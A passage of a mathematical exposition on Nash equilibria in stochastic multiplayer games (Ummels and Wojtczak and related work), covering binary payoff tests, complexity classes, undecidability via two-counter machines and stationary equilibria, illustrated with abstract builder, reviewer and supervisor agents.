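These punishments may be necessary even if the profile already has the right payoffs. In the original release example, suppose the builder works quickly, the reviewer sends everything back and the operator would wait at d. All three fail, and the token never reaches d, so the profile has both properties. Yet the reviewer can gain by approving, because the operator would then wait and no further outage could occur. With punishments added, the operator responds to an approval by deploying, so an outage still follows almost surely. By deploying, the operator also fails its own specification, which raises the separate question of whether it would carry out the threat.

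### Returning to pure strategies with finite memory

The punishment argument needs a pure profile because the agents must be able to recognise a deviation. If an agent is supposed to toss a fair coin at each visit but always chooses the same arrow, no single move proves that it has deviated.

An equilibrium may involve such randomness, so Ummels and Wojtczak remove it before they add the punishments. They delete every vertex where an agent listed with payoff 0 has positive value. They then merge the agents into one controller, as for the all-ones list. The controller's goal is for every agent listed with 1 to succeed and every agent listed with 0 to fail. The equilibrium gives the controller a strategy that achieves this goal almost surely, perhaps by randomising. In an MDP with such a goal, a pure finite-state strategy can do the same by repeatedly touring all the vertices of a suitable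 end component. Ummels and Wojtczak split this pure strategy into one strategy per agent and add the punishments.

If the joint plan has *m* memory states, the arena has *n* vertices and there are *k* agents, a machine with about *mn* + *k* states is enough for each agent. Before any deviation, the machine stores the plan's memory state and the last vertex, so it can detect a wrong move and identify the agent responsible, who owns the vertex the token has just left. Afterwards it stores only that agent's identity, because the punishments for parity specifications are positional.

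The skip-review example needs no memory, since the operator can always block at g. Another of Ummels and Wojtczak's games shows why the culprit's identity can matter. It can be read as two agents, A and B, both wanting an exclusive deployment slot. First A and then B can either accept that neither gets it or appeal to a coordinator, which must then give the slot to one of them. The coordinator succeeds only if neither appeals.

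The coordinator can deter both by giving the slot to whichever agent did not appeal. This takes one bit of memory and produces an equilibrium in which the coordinator succeeds and A and B fail. Without memory, the coordinator has no chance of success in any equilibrium, even if it can randomise. If it would give B the slot with positive probability, B appeals whenever it gets the chance. If it would always give the slot to A, A appeals at once.

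### Remembering violations

The theorem assigns each agent one value per vertex, regardless of what happened before the token arrived. This works only for prefix-independent specifications, those for which adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a run succeeds. Parity specifications are prefix-independent because they depend only on what happens infinitely often. Ummels notes that safety and reachability specifications generally are not.

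Suppose, for example, that the live vertex led back to s instead of keeping the token. The operator's specification would fail for good at the first visit to live. But in a game that starts at s, the operator can secure success by always blocking, so a test based only on the current vertex would wrongly treat the operator as still able to succeed after the token returned to s.

The remedy is to enlarge the arena, as for the investment rule. Here a two-state automaton gives every vertex a clean copy and a violated copy. Once the token visits live, it stays in the violated copies. The operator's parity specification gives the clean copies priority 0 and the violated copies priority 1. The specification's value at s is now 1 in the clean copy and 0 in the violated copy, as it should be. For a reachability specification, the automaton records success in the same way.

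In the arena as first described, this extra bit is unnecessary because the token never leaves live. When the bit is needed, agents with the same rule can share an automaton. Here one bit would be enough for all three agents, since the builder succeeds exactly when the other two fail.

### Testing a payoff list

The theorem turns the search for an equilibrium into a test on one MDP. With every specification in parity form, the algorithm has four steps:

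1. For each agent listed with payoff 0, solve its coalition game and delete every vertex where its value is positive.
2. Extend these deletions as in step 1 of the all-ones algorithm, so that no dead ends or risky chance vertices remain.
3. Among the remaining vertices, find the end components with exactly the listed payoffs. An agent's lowest priority there must be even if its listed payoff is 1, and odd if it is 0.
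4. Test whether the merged controller can reach one of these components from the starting vertex with probability one.

Step 3 uses the same recursive search as the all-ones algorithm. No agent has a 0 in the all-ones list, so step 1 deletes nothing in that case.

Ummels and Wojtczak omit step 2 because they state that the vertices left after step 1 never include a dead end. Their own game with the coordinator is a counterexample. At the coordinator's vertex, both A and B have value 0 because the coordinator can refuse either one. But one arrow leads to A's success and the other to B's, so step 1 deletes both destinations and leaves the coordinator with no move. The gap does not affect the theorem, since the run in the equilibrium never visits this vertex. A program implementing the test must delete such dead ends or count them as failures.

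In the skip-review example with the list 0, 1, 1, step 1 deletes live. Step 2 deletes nothing, because the operator can still block at g. The loop through s, r, d and release is an end component that contains the starting vertex. Its lowest priority is 1 for the builder and 0 for the other two, so the answer is yes.

### A gate that sometimes lets a change through

If an automatic filter replaces the operator at g, then g becomes a chance vertex. The filter catches 99 per cent of unreviewed changes and permanently revokes the builder's access when it catches one, so g has an arrow to the vertex blocked with probability 0.99 and an arrow to the vertex live with probability 0.01.

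The builder can now skip review and succeed with probability 0.01, whatever the others do. Its value at s is therefore positive, so no equilibrium gives it payoff 0. It can't have payoff 1 either, because it gets only one attempt. So no binary list is an equilibrium list in this arena. The payoffs in every equilibrium are 0.01, 0.99, 0.99, because the builder must receive at least its value and no profile gives it more.

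Finally, suppose the filter returns the token to s whenever it catches a change, instead of revoking access. The probability that *k* attempts all fail is 0.99ᵏ, which tends to zero. The builder is more likely than not to succeed within 69 attempts, and has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within 459. Over an infinite run it succeeds almost surely, and the only equilibrium payoffs are 1, 0, 0.

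| What happens at the gate | Builder's value at s | Payoffs in every equilibrium (builder, reviewer, operator) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can block for good | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| A filter lets 1% through and otherwise revokes access | 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 |
| A filter lets 1% through and otherwise allows a retry | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The filter is equally accurate in the last two rows, so the difference comes entirely from the revocation. Limiting the number of attempts gives the builder a probability of success between those two. With ten attempts, for example, it is about 0.096.

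A better filter doesn't restore a binary equilibrium. Two independent filters in a row would reduce the leak to 0.0001, but the builder's value would still be positive. Guaranteed safety in this example needs an agent, or a fixed rule, that can close the gate with no chance of error. The absence of a binary equilibrium does not mean that the system is dangerous, because the test gives the same result for a leak of one in a billion as for a leak of one half.

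### Some equilibrium always exists

The arena with the revoking filter still has an equilibrium, although not a binary one, because every finite arena with omega-regular specifications has an equilibrium in pure finite-state strategies. This theorem dates from 2004, but its first proof had a gap, which Ummels and Wojtczak closed in their 2011 paper.

They extend the condition on vertex values to payoffs between 0 and 1. They call a profile favourable if, after every history that can occur, each agent's chance of success is at least its value at the current vertex:

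Pr(*i* succeeds | *h*) ≥ valᵢ(*v*ₕ).

Every equilibrium is favourable, since otherwise some agent could gain by switching to an optimal strategy partway through the run. Conversely, adding punishments turns any favourable pure profile into an equilibrium with the same payoffs. If an agent deviates, the others punish it so that it gets at most its value at that vertex, which is no more than the original profile gave it.

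The 2004 proof gave every agent an optimal strategy for its own coalition game and added punishments, on the assumption that any choice of optimal strategies would work. Ummels and Wojtczak's counterexample has two agents and no randomness. It can be retold with a builder that either withdraws a change, in which case both agents fail, or submits it to a reviewer. The reviewer then approves it with or without filing an audit record. The builder succeeds either way, but the reviewer succeeds only if it files the record.

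At the start, the reviewer's value is 0 because the builder could withdraw. Every reviewer strategy is therefore optimal from the start, even approving without a record. If the reviewer does that and the builder makes its optimal choice to submit, the payoffs are 1, 0. No punishment can make these payoffs stable, because once the token reaches the reviewer, the reviewer can secure success by filing the record, and the others have no later move to punish it. Every equilibrium of this game has payoffs 1, 1.

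Choosing strategies that remain optimal throughout the run fixes this problem. For parity specifications, positional strategies that are optimal from every vertex have this property. If every agent uses one, each secures at least its value at every point of the run, so the profile is favourable and the punishment argument applies.

The construction can produce an equilibrium in which every agent fails, because it requires each agent only to secure its own value, and where that value is 0, every strategy is optimal. In the original release example, it may select quick work, a reviewer that sends everything back and an operator that would wait at d, because the run then visits only vertices where all three values are 0.

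Finding an arbitrary equilibrium can also be harder than testing a given binary list. In a game between one agent and a coalition with the opposite goal, every equilibrium gives both sides their values. A fast method for finding any equilibrium would therefore also compute exact values, and no polynomial-time algorithm for that was known when Ummels and Wojtczak wrote. Testing a binary list only requires finding where values are zero.

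Ummels also gives an algorithm for a case that allows one fractional payoff. It decides whether some equilibrium gives one chosen agent at least a probability *p* of success and gives all the others payoff 1. The algorithm looks for a part of the arena from which the token can always reach an end component where all the others succeed. At every vertex in this part, the chosen agent's best chance of reaching a component where it succeeds too must be at least its value. The exact probabilities matter here because this chance and the value may both lie strictly between 0 and 1. For most other demands that leave some payoffs open, no algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists.

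### What the test costs

With parity specifications, steps 2 to 4 take polynomial time, as they do for the all-ones list. Step 1 is the difficult part, because it has to determine where the agents listed with 0 have positive value. As a result, the general binary test is known to take polynomial time only if the number of priorities has a fixed limit. This includes Büchi specifications, which need just two priorities.

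Three other forms of specification appear in the results. A Streett specification is a set of rules of the form "if this set of vertices recurs, so does that one", all of which must hold. A Rabin specification is the negation of a Streett specification. A Muller specification lists exactly which sets of labels may recur. The table gives Ummels and Wojtczak's 2011 results on the complexity of deciding whether a binary list is an equilibrium list.

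| Form of the specifications | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, with a fixed limit on the number of priorities | polynomial time | practical in principle for large arenas |
| Parity, without a limit | in UP and coUP | every answer, yes or no, has exactly one short proof of a suitable kind |
| Streett | NP-complete | every yes has a short proof, which may be hard to find |
| Rabin | P^NP[log]-complete | polynomial time plus a logarithmic number of questions to a solver for NP problems |
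| Muller | PSPACE-complete | among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory |

The Streett problem is NP-hard even with two agents and no randomness. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses. At each clause, the first agent picks a literal from it, and the second agent then picks the next clause. The first agent always succeeds. The second succeeds if, for every variable, the variable and its negation are either both picked infinitely often or both picked only finitely often.

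The list 1, 0 is an equilibrium list exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. If it has one, the first agent always picks literals that the assignment makes true. Some literal must recur, but its negation never appears, so the second agent fails whatever it does. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, any fixed choice of literals includes some variable at one clause and its negation at another. The second agent can then succeed by sending the token back and forth between these two clauses forever. It is enough to consider fixed choices because the first agent's best punishment is positional.

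For Rabin specifications, a similar construction gives a game that has the required equilibrium exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, whereas the ring of clauses from the all-ones case gives a game that has it exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Ummels and Wojtczak combine the two kinds of game by adding vertices that lead to two games. If the added vertex is a chance vertex that leads to each game with probability 1/2, the resulting arena has the required equilibrium only if both games have it. If the vertex belongs to an agent listed with payoff 1, only one of them needs to have it. The test can therefore encode any combination of "and" and "or" over questions about whether formulas are satisfiable or unsatisfiable, which makes it P^NP[log]-hard.

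This result corrects the 2009 paper, in which Ummels and Wojtczak placed the Rabin problem in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. The coNP bound still holds if the number of agents has a fixed limit.

The matching algorithm for Rabin specifications considers every pair of a vertex and an agent listed with 0, and uses an NP solver to count the pairs with value 0. With 100 vertices and ten such agents, there are 1,000 pairs, and binary search finds the count in about ten queries, whereas querying each pair separately would take too many. The algorithm then uses one last query to ask for a set of exactly that many pairs, a proof of positive value for every pair outside the set, and suitable end components. Since the proofs rule out every pair outside the set and the set has the right size, it must contain exactly the pairs with value 0.

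## When only one agent's guarantee matters

The test for binary lists requires a 0 or a 1 for every agent, but the operator of a shared system may care about only one agent's entry. If that agent is a safety supervisor, the operator wants an equilibrium in which the supervisor's specification holds with probability one, and may not mind how often the other agents succeed. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that no algorithm can test whether such an equilibrium exists, even though this condition demands less than a full list does.

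Three checks still settle many arenas:

- If the supervisor's value at the starting vertex is 1, the answer is yes. Some equilibrium always exists, and every equilibrium gives the supervisor at least its value.
- If the supervisor's specification cannot hold almost surely even when all the agents cooperate, the answer is no.
- If some binary list with a 1 for the supervisor passes the test for binary lists, the answer is yes. With ten agents, there are 2⁹ = 512 such lists.

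In the remaining arenas, the supervisor depends on agents whose equilibrium payoffs may be fractions.

### A supervisor that has to toss a coin

One of Ummels and Wojtczak's games, retold here with a supervisor, shows how fractions arise. A planner and an analyst both want the only supervised slot on a server. Each can wait for the supervisor to assign the slot, or leave and run its job elsewhere, where it succeeds half the time. The supervisor's safety specification is that neither agent leaves.

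| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token goes |
|---|---|---|
| u (start) | planner | "wait" leads to w, "leave" gives the planner a 1/2 chance of success and makes the others fail |
| w | analyst | "wait" leads to x, "leave" gives the analyst a 1/2 chance of success and makes the others fail |
| x | supervisor | one arrow gives the planner the slot, the other gives it to the analyst, and the supervisor succeeds either way |

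If the supervisor always gives the slot to the planner, the analyst has payoff 0 and gains by leaving. If it always gives the slot to the analyst, the planner leaves. So no equilibrium in pure strategies gives the supervisor any chance of success. If the supervisor instead assigns the slot by tossing a fair coin, the planner and the analyst each have payoff 1/2, which is what they would get by leaving. The profile is then an equilibrium, and the supervisor has payoff 1. The coin must be exactly fair, because an agent that gets the slot with probability less than 1/2 gains by leaving.

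All four binary lists with a 1 for the supervisor fail in this arena. The planner and the analyst can each guarantee itself a payoff of 1/2 by leaving, so neither can have payoff 0 if the token reaches its vertex. They also cannot both have payoff 1.

An auditor who wants pure strategies could add a chance vertex between w and x that tosses the coin publicly. The supervisor would then need only one bit of memory to follow the result.

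### Turning a program into an arena

By the theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary arena has a Nash equilibrium in which the designated agent succeeds almost surely. This is true even for arenas with ten agents where each agent's specification is only that the token reaches one of certain terminal vertices, which it can never leave. The run in the proof almost surely reaches a terminal vertex, so the designated agent's specification could equally be the safety specification of never reaching a terminal vertex where it fails.

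The proof translates computer programs into arenas. It uses two-counter machines, which are programs that store just two whole numbers and have three kinds of instruction:

- Add one to a counter and go to a given instruction.
- If a counter is zero, go to one instruction. Otherwise subtract one from it and go to another.
- Halt.

These machines are simple, but they can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever halts. Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into an arena in which the designated agent has the required equilibrium if and only if the machine runs forever. An algorithm for the equilibrium question would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

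For example, a machine could check the even numbers above 2 in turn and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The corresponding arena has the required equilibrium if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The ten agents are the designated agent, which keeps track of the counters, a selector, which picks the next instruction, and eight watchers. Each round of the game represents one step of the machine and goes as follows:

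1. The watchers on duty may quit. A watcher of type A that quits succeeds with probability 1/3, and one of type B with probability 1/6. The designated agent and the selector then fail.
2. If nobody quits, chance decides what happens next. With probability 1/2, the selector picks the next instruction and a new round begins. With probability 1/4 each, the token goes to a test of the first or the second counter, and the game ends there.
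3. In a test, the designated agent repeatedly chooses between "stop" and "toss". A toss ends the test with probability 1/2 and otherwise lets the agent choose again. To show that a counter has the value *i*, the agent tosses *i* times and then stops.

The agent therefore stops with probability 1/2ⁱ, which encodes the counter's value i. At the start, and after an instruction that successfully tests the counter for zero, the agent can only stop, so the probability is 1.

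The designated agent succeeds whenever the game ends in a test, whatever the test's outcome. If the machine runs forever and nobody quits, the game almost surely ends in a test, so the designated agent gets payoff 1. If the machine halts, the token has a positive probability of reaching the halt instruction, where the designated agent fails.

The game lasts only two rounds on average, so the agents almost never play out a long computation. But the designated agent's strategy has to specify the right number of tosses for every round the game might reach.

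### How the watchers enforce exact arithmetic

The designated agent succeeds at the end of every test, so it has no reason of its own to show the right values. The watchers give it one by quitting if it shows a wrong value.

Each counter has two pairs of watchers, each made up of an A and a B. One pair compares the value in round 1 with the value in round 2, then round 3 with round 4, and so on. The other pair compares round 2 with round 3, then round 4 with round 5, and so on.

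Let *c* be the probability that stores the counter in the first of the two rounds, and *c*′ the one that stores it in the second. Suppose the machine adds one to this counter between the rounds. In a first-round test, watcher A succeeds whenever a toss ends the test, and three times out of four when the designated agent gets to stop, so A succeeds with probability 1 − *c*/4. In a second-round test, A succeeds only if the designated agent gets to stop, which happens with probability *c*′. In both tests, B succeeds whenever A fails.

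The token reaches the first test with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/8. So the probability that A succeeds within these two rounds is

*p* = 1/4 · (1 − *c*/4) + 1/8 · *c*′ = 1/4 − *c*/16 + *c*′/8.

This equals 1/4 exactly when *c*′ = *c*/2, so the stored value has gone up by one. For other instructions, the arena changes how often A succeeds when the designated agent stops in the second test. If the counter should stay the same, A succeeds half the time, and *p* = 1/4 requires *c*′ = *c*. If it should go down by one, A succeeds a quarter of the time, and *p* = 1/4 requires *c*′ = 2*c*.

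The payoffs for quitting force *p* to be exactly 1/4. If nobody quits, the token eventually reaches a test of this counter with probability 1/2, and exactly one of A and B succeeds there. Their payoffs *a* and *b* therefore add up to 1/2. Watcher A stays only if *a* is at least 1/3, and B stays only if *b* is at least 1/6, so *a* must be exactly 1/3. With probability 1/4, the game continues beyond both rounds and the pair starts again with a payoff *a*″ for A. This gives

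*a* = *p* + *a*″/4.

By the same argument, *a*″ must also be 1/3, so *p* = 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, and a later error cannot make up for an earlier one.

Suppose a counter has the value 2, so that *c* = 1/4, and the machine adds one to it. The table gives the watchers' payoffs for three values that the designated agent might show in the next round, if it makes no other errors.

| Value shown next | *c*′ | Payoff of A if it stays | Payoff of B if it stays | Who gains by quitting |
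|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (too low) | 1/4 | 67/192 ≈ 0.349 | 29/192 ≈ 0.151 | B |
| 3 (correct) | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/6 | nobody |
| 4 (too high) | 1/16 | 125/384 ≈ 0.326 | 67/384 ≈ 0.174 | A |

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) contains an earlier version of the proof that uses slightly different tests and expresses this check as a sum of binary numbers. For the step from 2 to 3, the sum is 0.0011111 + 0.0000001 = 0.01, which is 1/4. The sum is exactly 1/4 only if the single 1 in the second number lines up with the last 1 in the first.

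The same check detects a wrong choice of instruction. If the counter is positive but the selector picks the instruction for zero, the designated agent can only show *c*′ = 1, although *c* is less than 1. If the counter is zero and the selector picks the subtraction, the check requires *c*′ = 2, which is impossible because *c*′ is a probability.

Without the selector, the designated agent might choose between two instructions at random, and the watchers would then check only an average over both branches. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the selector does not randomise here in an equilibrium where the designated agent succeeds almost surely. If it did, its payoff would be at least 1/4 after the instruction for zero and at most 1/6 after the subtraction, so it could gain by always choosing the former. If all strategies must be pure, the designated agent can take over the selector's job, and nine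 agents are enough.

### Equilibria that no finite table can describe

Some arenas have an equilibrium in which the designated agent succeeds almost surely, but no such equilibrium in finite-state strategies. One example is the arena for the machine that adds one to its first counter forever. After *n* additions, the designated agent has to stop with probability exactly 1/2ⁿ. It therefore needs a different probability in every round, but a finite-state profile can produce only finitely many.

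Ummels and Wojtczak make the difference as large as possible by adding an agent that moves first. This agent can either leave with payoff 1, which makes all the others fail, or start the game, in which case it succeeds exactly when the designated agent does. It is willing to start the game only if the designated agent is certain to succeed. The designated agent can get payoff 1 in an equilibrium with infinite memory, but it gets 0 in every finite-state equilibrium.

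The strategy is simple. A few lines of code with an integer variable can count the rounds and toss the coin the right number of times. In the general construction, the designated agent can likewise run the two-counter machine alongside the game. But an auditor cannot write the strategy as a finite table.

The question is still undecidable if an operator accepts only finite-state strategies. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this with a construction that now has 14 agents. They add a third counter, which must go up by one in every round, and four watchers for it, and they let the designated agent succeed if the machine halts. Finite memory is enough if the machine halts, but if it never does, the third counter grows forever and the designated agent needs infinite memory. The required finite-state equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the machine halts.

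For finite-state strategies, a search can confirm every positive answer. In the pure case, a program can list all finite-state profiles in order of size and check each one. It eventually finds a suitable equilibrium if one exists, and otherwise it runs forever. No computable function of the arena can bound the memory needed, because the program could then stop at that bound and answer no.

Without the restriction to finite memory, no search can confirm even all the positive answers. Suppose auditors agreed on a reliable proof format that a program could check, and every arena with the required equilibrium had a proof in this format. A program could then confirm every positive answer by going through all possible proofs. Machines that run forever correspond to positive answers, so the program would also confirm that every such machine never halts, which no program can do. So for any reliable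 format that a program can check, some arena has the required equilibrium but no proof of it in that format.

### How many agents the proof needs

*On Pure Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Das, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) reduced the number of agents to five for pure strategies, with or without the restriction to finite memory. Its arena has one designated agent and four watchers, who check all the counters together.

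The method stores the first counter as 1/2ⁱ and the second as 1/3ⁱ. Each watcher's payoff now depends on a sum of errors from both counters. An error in the first counter is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, and an error in the second has a power of 3 as its denominator. Two such errors cannot cancel, so their sum is zero only if both counters are correct. For finite-state strategies, a third counter uses powers of 1/5. The argument requires pure strategies, because a designated agent that randomised could produce intermediate probabilities that make the errors cancel.

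| Strategies allowed | Agents in Ummels and Wojtczak's proof | Agents in Das and colleagues' proof |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 10 | not covered |
| Pure | 9 | 5 |
| Finite-state | 14 | not covered |
| Pure and finite-state | 13 | 5 |

Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, still cites ten agents for the unrestricted case. None of these proofs covers arenas with fewer than five agents, and Ummels and Wojtczak thought it plausible that an algorithm exists for two agents.

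### Why binary lists escape the problem

The watchers can check the arithmetic only because their payoffs are strictly between 0 and 1. A watcher with payoff 1 would have no reason to quit, whatever the designated agent did, while one with payoff 0 would always quit, because quitting gives it a positive chance of success. Either way, its decision would not depend on the value of a counter. So in an arena built from a machine that runs forever, all 512 lists of 0/1 payoffs that give the designated agent a 1 fail, although the required equilibrium exists.

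For the same reason, the proof does not contradict the theorem on binary payoffs, whose test depends only on the support. The watchers' decisions depend on the exact probabilities. If quitting gave A a payoff of 0.34 instead of 1/3, the two payoffs for quitting would add up to more than 1/2. One watcher would then always gain by quitting, and the answer would be no for every machine.

Ummels and Wojtczak show that a single controller that owns every agent's vertices also faces an undecidable problem if it cannot randomise and must keep each on-duty A's probability of success at exactly 1/3 from the start of every round. The difficulty therefore doesn't stem from the large number of agents. They note that algorithms do exist for a single controller that has to meet several probability thresholds only at the start of the run. In an equilibrium, the watchers impose the stricter requirement because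 they can reconsider whether to quit each time they are on duty.

### Whether real systems contain such arenas

The parts of the construction are ordinary. Real agents may be able to go elsewhere, inspections may happen at random times, and a supervisor may keep a record of earlier rounds. A designer could combine these features without intending to simulate a computer.

Equilibrium questions can be undecidable even when the environment involves no chance. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, study games without chance vertices in which an agent's payoff is its long-run average reward. Whether such a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is decidable for pure strategies but undecidable if the agents may randomise.

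The precision the proof requires is much less realistic. If the designated agent fails to add one to a counter at *i*, watcher B gains only 1/2ⁱ⁺⁴ by quitting. When the counter is at 2, the gain is 1/64. At 20, it is about one extra success in 17 million games. If the watchers ignored gains below 0.005, they would not punish a single missed addition when the counter was at 4 or higher.

Distant steps of the computation hardly affect the designated agent's own payoff. The game continues for another 100 rounds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The agent's highest possible payoff in this simulation therefore differs by only that amount between a machine that halts after 100 steps and one that runs forever, although the answer to the exact question is different for the two machines.

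*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) supports the view that exactness is the main obstacle. In the games it studies, every run ends with probability one, whatever the agents do. The exact question is still undecidable, but an approximate version is decidable. Unlimited memory also matters, because the exact question becomes decidable if every agent must use a stationary strategy, a known result restated in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025).

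A deployed system therefore seems unlikely to reproduce the whole construction, including its exact probabilities and agents that respond to arbitrarily small gains. But the theorem still implies that a verification tool that accepts every arena and checks only the supervisor's payoff must sometimes fail to answer or give a wrong answer.

A designer can often avoid the question by giving the supervisor more control. In the server example, removing the two "leave" arrows raises the supervisor's value to 1. The supervisor's specification then holds with probability 1 in every equilibrium, and the supervisor no longer needs to toss a fair coin.

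## Searching for small, approximate or risk-sensitive equilibria

No algorithm can search all strategies for an equilibrium in which a supervisor's specification holds almost surely. An analyst can instead search a smaller set of strategies, accept approximately stable equilibria, or assume that the agents judge risk by something other than their average success. Each of these makes the search possible but changes what it means to find no equilibrium.

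If a search limited to strategies with bounded memory finds an equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses more memory. The search can check this because, once the other agents' strategies are fixed as finite tables, a deviating agent faces a finite MDP, and an algorithm can compute its highest success probability over all strategies.

### One fixed arrow at each vertex

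The smallest search covers positional profiles. Ummels and Wojtczak check a given profile in three steps:

1. Follow the fixed arrows, which turn the arena into a Markov chain, and compute each agent's payoff. Reject the profile if a payoff lies outside the required range.
2. For each agent in turn, free its arrows again while the others keep theirs. Compute the agent's highest success probability in the resulting MDP.
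3. Accept the profile if no agent's highest probability exceeds its payoff.

Each check takes polynomial time, but there can be too many profiles to check one by one. Forty vertices with two arrows each allow about a trillion. The problem is NP-complete for all the forms of specification described so far, and NP-hard even with two agents.

The hardness proof encodes a logical formula with *n* variables as the problem of finding an equilibrium in which the first agent has payoff 1 and the second has exactly 1/2. Each literal (a variable or its negation) has a vertex where the first agent decides whether the second succeeds, in effect declaring the literal true or false. Chance sends the token to each of the two vertices for variable *i* with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. With probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, it sends the token to a test in which chance usually picks a clause and the second agent picks a literal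 from it.

Let *a*ᵢ be the number of true literals among variable *i* and its negation, and let *s* be the second agent's probability of success in the test, which is always positive. The required payoff of 1/2 then means, after multiplying by 2ⁿ⁺¹, that

*s* + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ · 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 2ⁿ.

So *s* must be a whole number, and therefore 1. Every clause then contains a true literal. The last variable's *a*ₙ must also be odd, so it is 1, and the same argument applies to the other variables in reverse order. Each variable is therefore true or false but not both, and the formula is satisfied.

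Adding a third agent extends the proof to the question of whether a designated agent can succeed almost surely. The third agent succeeds exactly when the second fails, and either can leave at the start for a payoff of 1/2. If both stay, each must therefore have a payoff of exactly 1/2.

A positional search misses some useful equilibria. It fails on the server example, where the supervisor has to toss a coin, and on the deployment-slot example, where the coordinator has to remember who appealed.

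### Coin tosses without memory

A stationary profile may toss coins, so its tables contain real numbers and a program cannot try them all. Ummels and Wojtczak instead express the search as a sentence about real numbers. Their algorithm first guesses which arrows have positive probability. The sentence then says that three groups of numbers exist:

- For each arrow from *v* to *w*, its probability α(*v*, *w*).
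- For each agent and vertex, the agent's payoff *z*(*v*) if the token starts there.
- For each agent and vertex, an upper bound *r*(*v*) on what the agent could achieve from there by deviating.

Except where success or failure is already settled, the payoffs satisfy *z*(*v*) = Σ α(*v*, *w*) · *z*(*w*), summed over the arrows from *v*. The bounds *r* satisfy the same equation at vertices that the agent does not own. At its own vertices, *r*(*v*) must be at least *r*(*w*) for every arrow from *v* to *w*, because the agent could take any of them. At the starting vertex, *r* must not exceed *z*, so the agent cannot gain by deviating.

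In the server example, if the supervisor's payoff must be 1, only the fair coin satisfies these conditions.

Known algorithms decide such sentences with polynomial memory, so the search is in PSPACE. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, showed that when payoffs depend only on the terminal vertex reached, the search is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of such problems, ∃R, contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. The result holds even for seven agents in an arena without cycles. Working backwards from the end of such an arena quickly finds some equilibrium, but it may not have the required payoffs.

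In arenas with cycles, a stationary equilibrium may not exist, and Hansen and Sølvsten show that deciding whether one exists is also ∃R-complete, even if every agent has a safety specification. Without chance vertices, however, Alluwaym and colleagues prove that a stationary equilibrium always exists for safety and reachability specifications and for parity specifications with priorities 0, 1 and 2, and they show how to find one in polynomial time.

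Such an equilibrium may require agents to choose at random even without chance vertices. In the paper's example, six agents sit in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour. Every second agent wants the token to leave its neighbourhood (itself and its two neighbours), and the other three want it to stay in theirs. If the three agents that want the token to leave all pass it left, the others do best to pass it straight back, and it moves back and forth between two agents forever. But an agent that wants the token to leave could then succeed by passing it right instead. The other fixed choices fail in similar ways, so no positional profile is an equilibrium from every starting vertex.

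### A best payoff of √p

Ummels and Wojtczak use a game with four agents to show why the search for stationary equilibria is hard to place in a lower complexity class. The game can be retold with a supervisor who awards a bonus, an inspector, and two workers, A and B, who take turns waiting for the bonus. A's turn goes as follows, and B's turn is the same with the workers' roles swapped.

| Stage | Who moves | What happens |
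|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "leave" gives A a 1/2 chance of success and makes the supervisor fail; "stay" leads to stage 2 |
| 2 | chance | with probability *p*, an inspection ends the game: the inspector succeeds, and A succeeds with probability 1/2; otherwise stage 3 follows |
| 3 | supervisor | "award" ends the game with success for A and failure for the inspector; "pass" starts B's turn |

The supervisor succeeds if neither worker leaves, and a worker fails if the game ends on the other's turn. Suppose the supervisor passes with probability *x* each time. At the start of a worker's own turn, its payoff from staying is

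(*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)) / (1 − (1 − *p*)²*x*²).

The numerator is the probability of success on this turn, and the denominator accounts for the possibility that the turn comes round again. The worker stays if this payoff is at least 1/2, which simplifies to (1 − *p*)*x*² − 2*x* + 1 ≥ 0, or *x* ≤ 1/(1 + √*p*).

The inspector's payoff is *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*x*), so it does best when the supervisor passes as often as possible. At the largest *x* that keeps the workers in the game, this payoff is exactly √*p*, and treating the two workers differently cannot raise it.

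For *p* = 1/4, the best *x* is 2/3 and the inspector gets 1/2. For *p* = 1/2, the best *x* is 2 − √2, about 0.586, and the inspector gets about 0.707. Because 2 − √2 is irrational, a table of fractions cannot represent this equilibrium exactly, even though every probability in the arena is a fraction.

Irrational numbers also make comparisons difficult. The square-root-sum problem asks whether the square roots of given whole numbers add up to at least a given whole number *k*. For example, √5 + √6 + √11 is about 8.002, so rounding each root to one decimal place is not enough to compare the sum with 8. Longer sums may need far more digits.

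Ummels and Wojtczak build an arena from such a sum. Let *d* be the sum of the given numbers *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ. The arena contains one copy of the four-agent game for each number, with *p* = *d*ᵢ/*d*² in copy *i*, and a copy is picked at random. The inspector's best payoff is then the sum of the square roots divided by *dn*. Before the game, the inspector can leave with a payoff of *k*/(*dn*), but then the supervisor fails. So a stationary equilibrium in which the supervisor succeeds almost surely exists exactly when the sum of the square roots is at least *k*.

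When they wrote, it had been an open question since the 1970s whether the square-root-sum problem lies in NP, or even in the larger polynomial hierarchy. Proving that the stationary search lies in either class would have proved the same for the square-root-sum problem.

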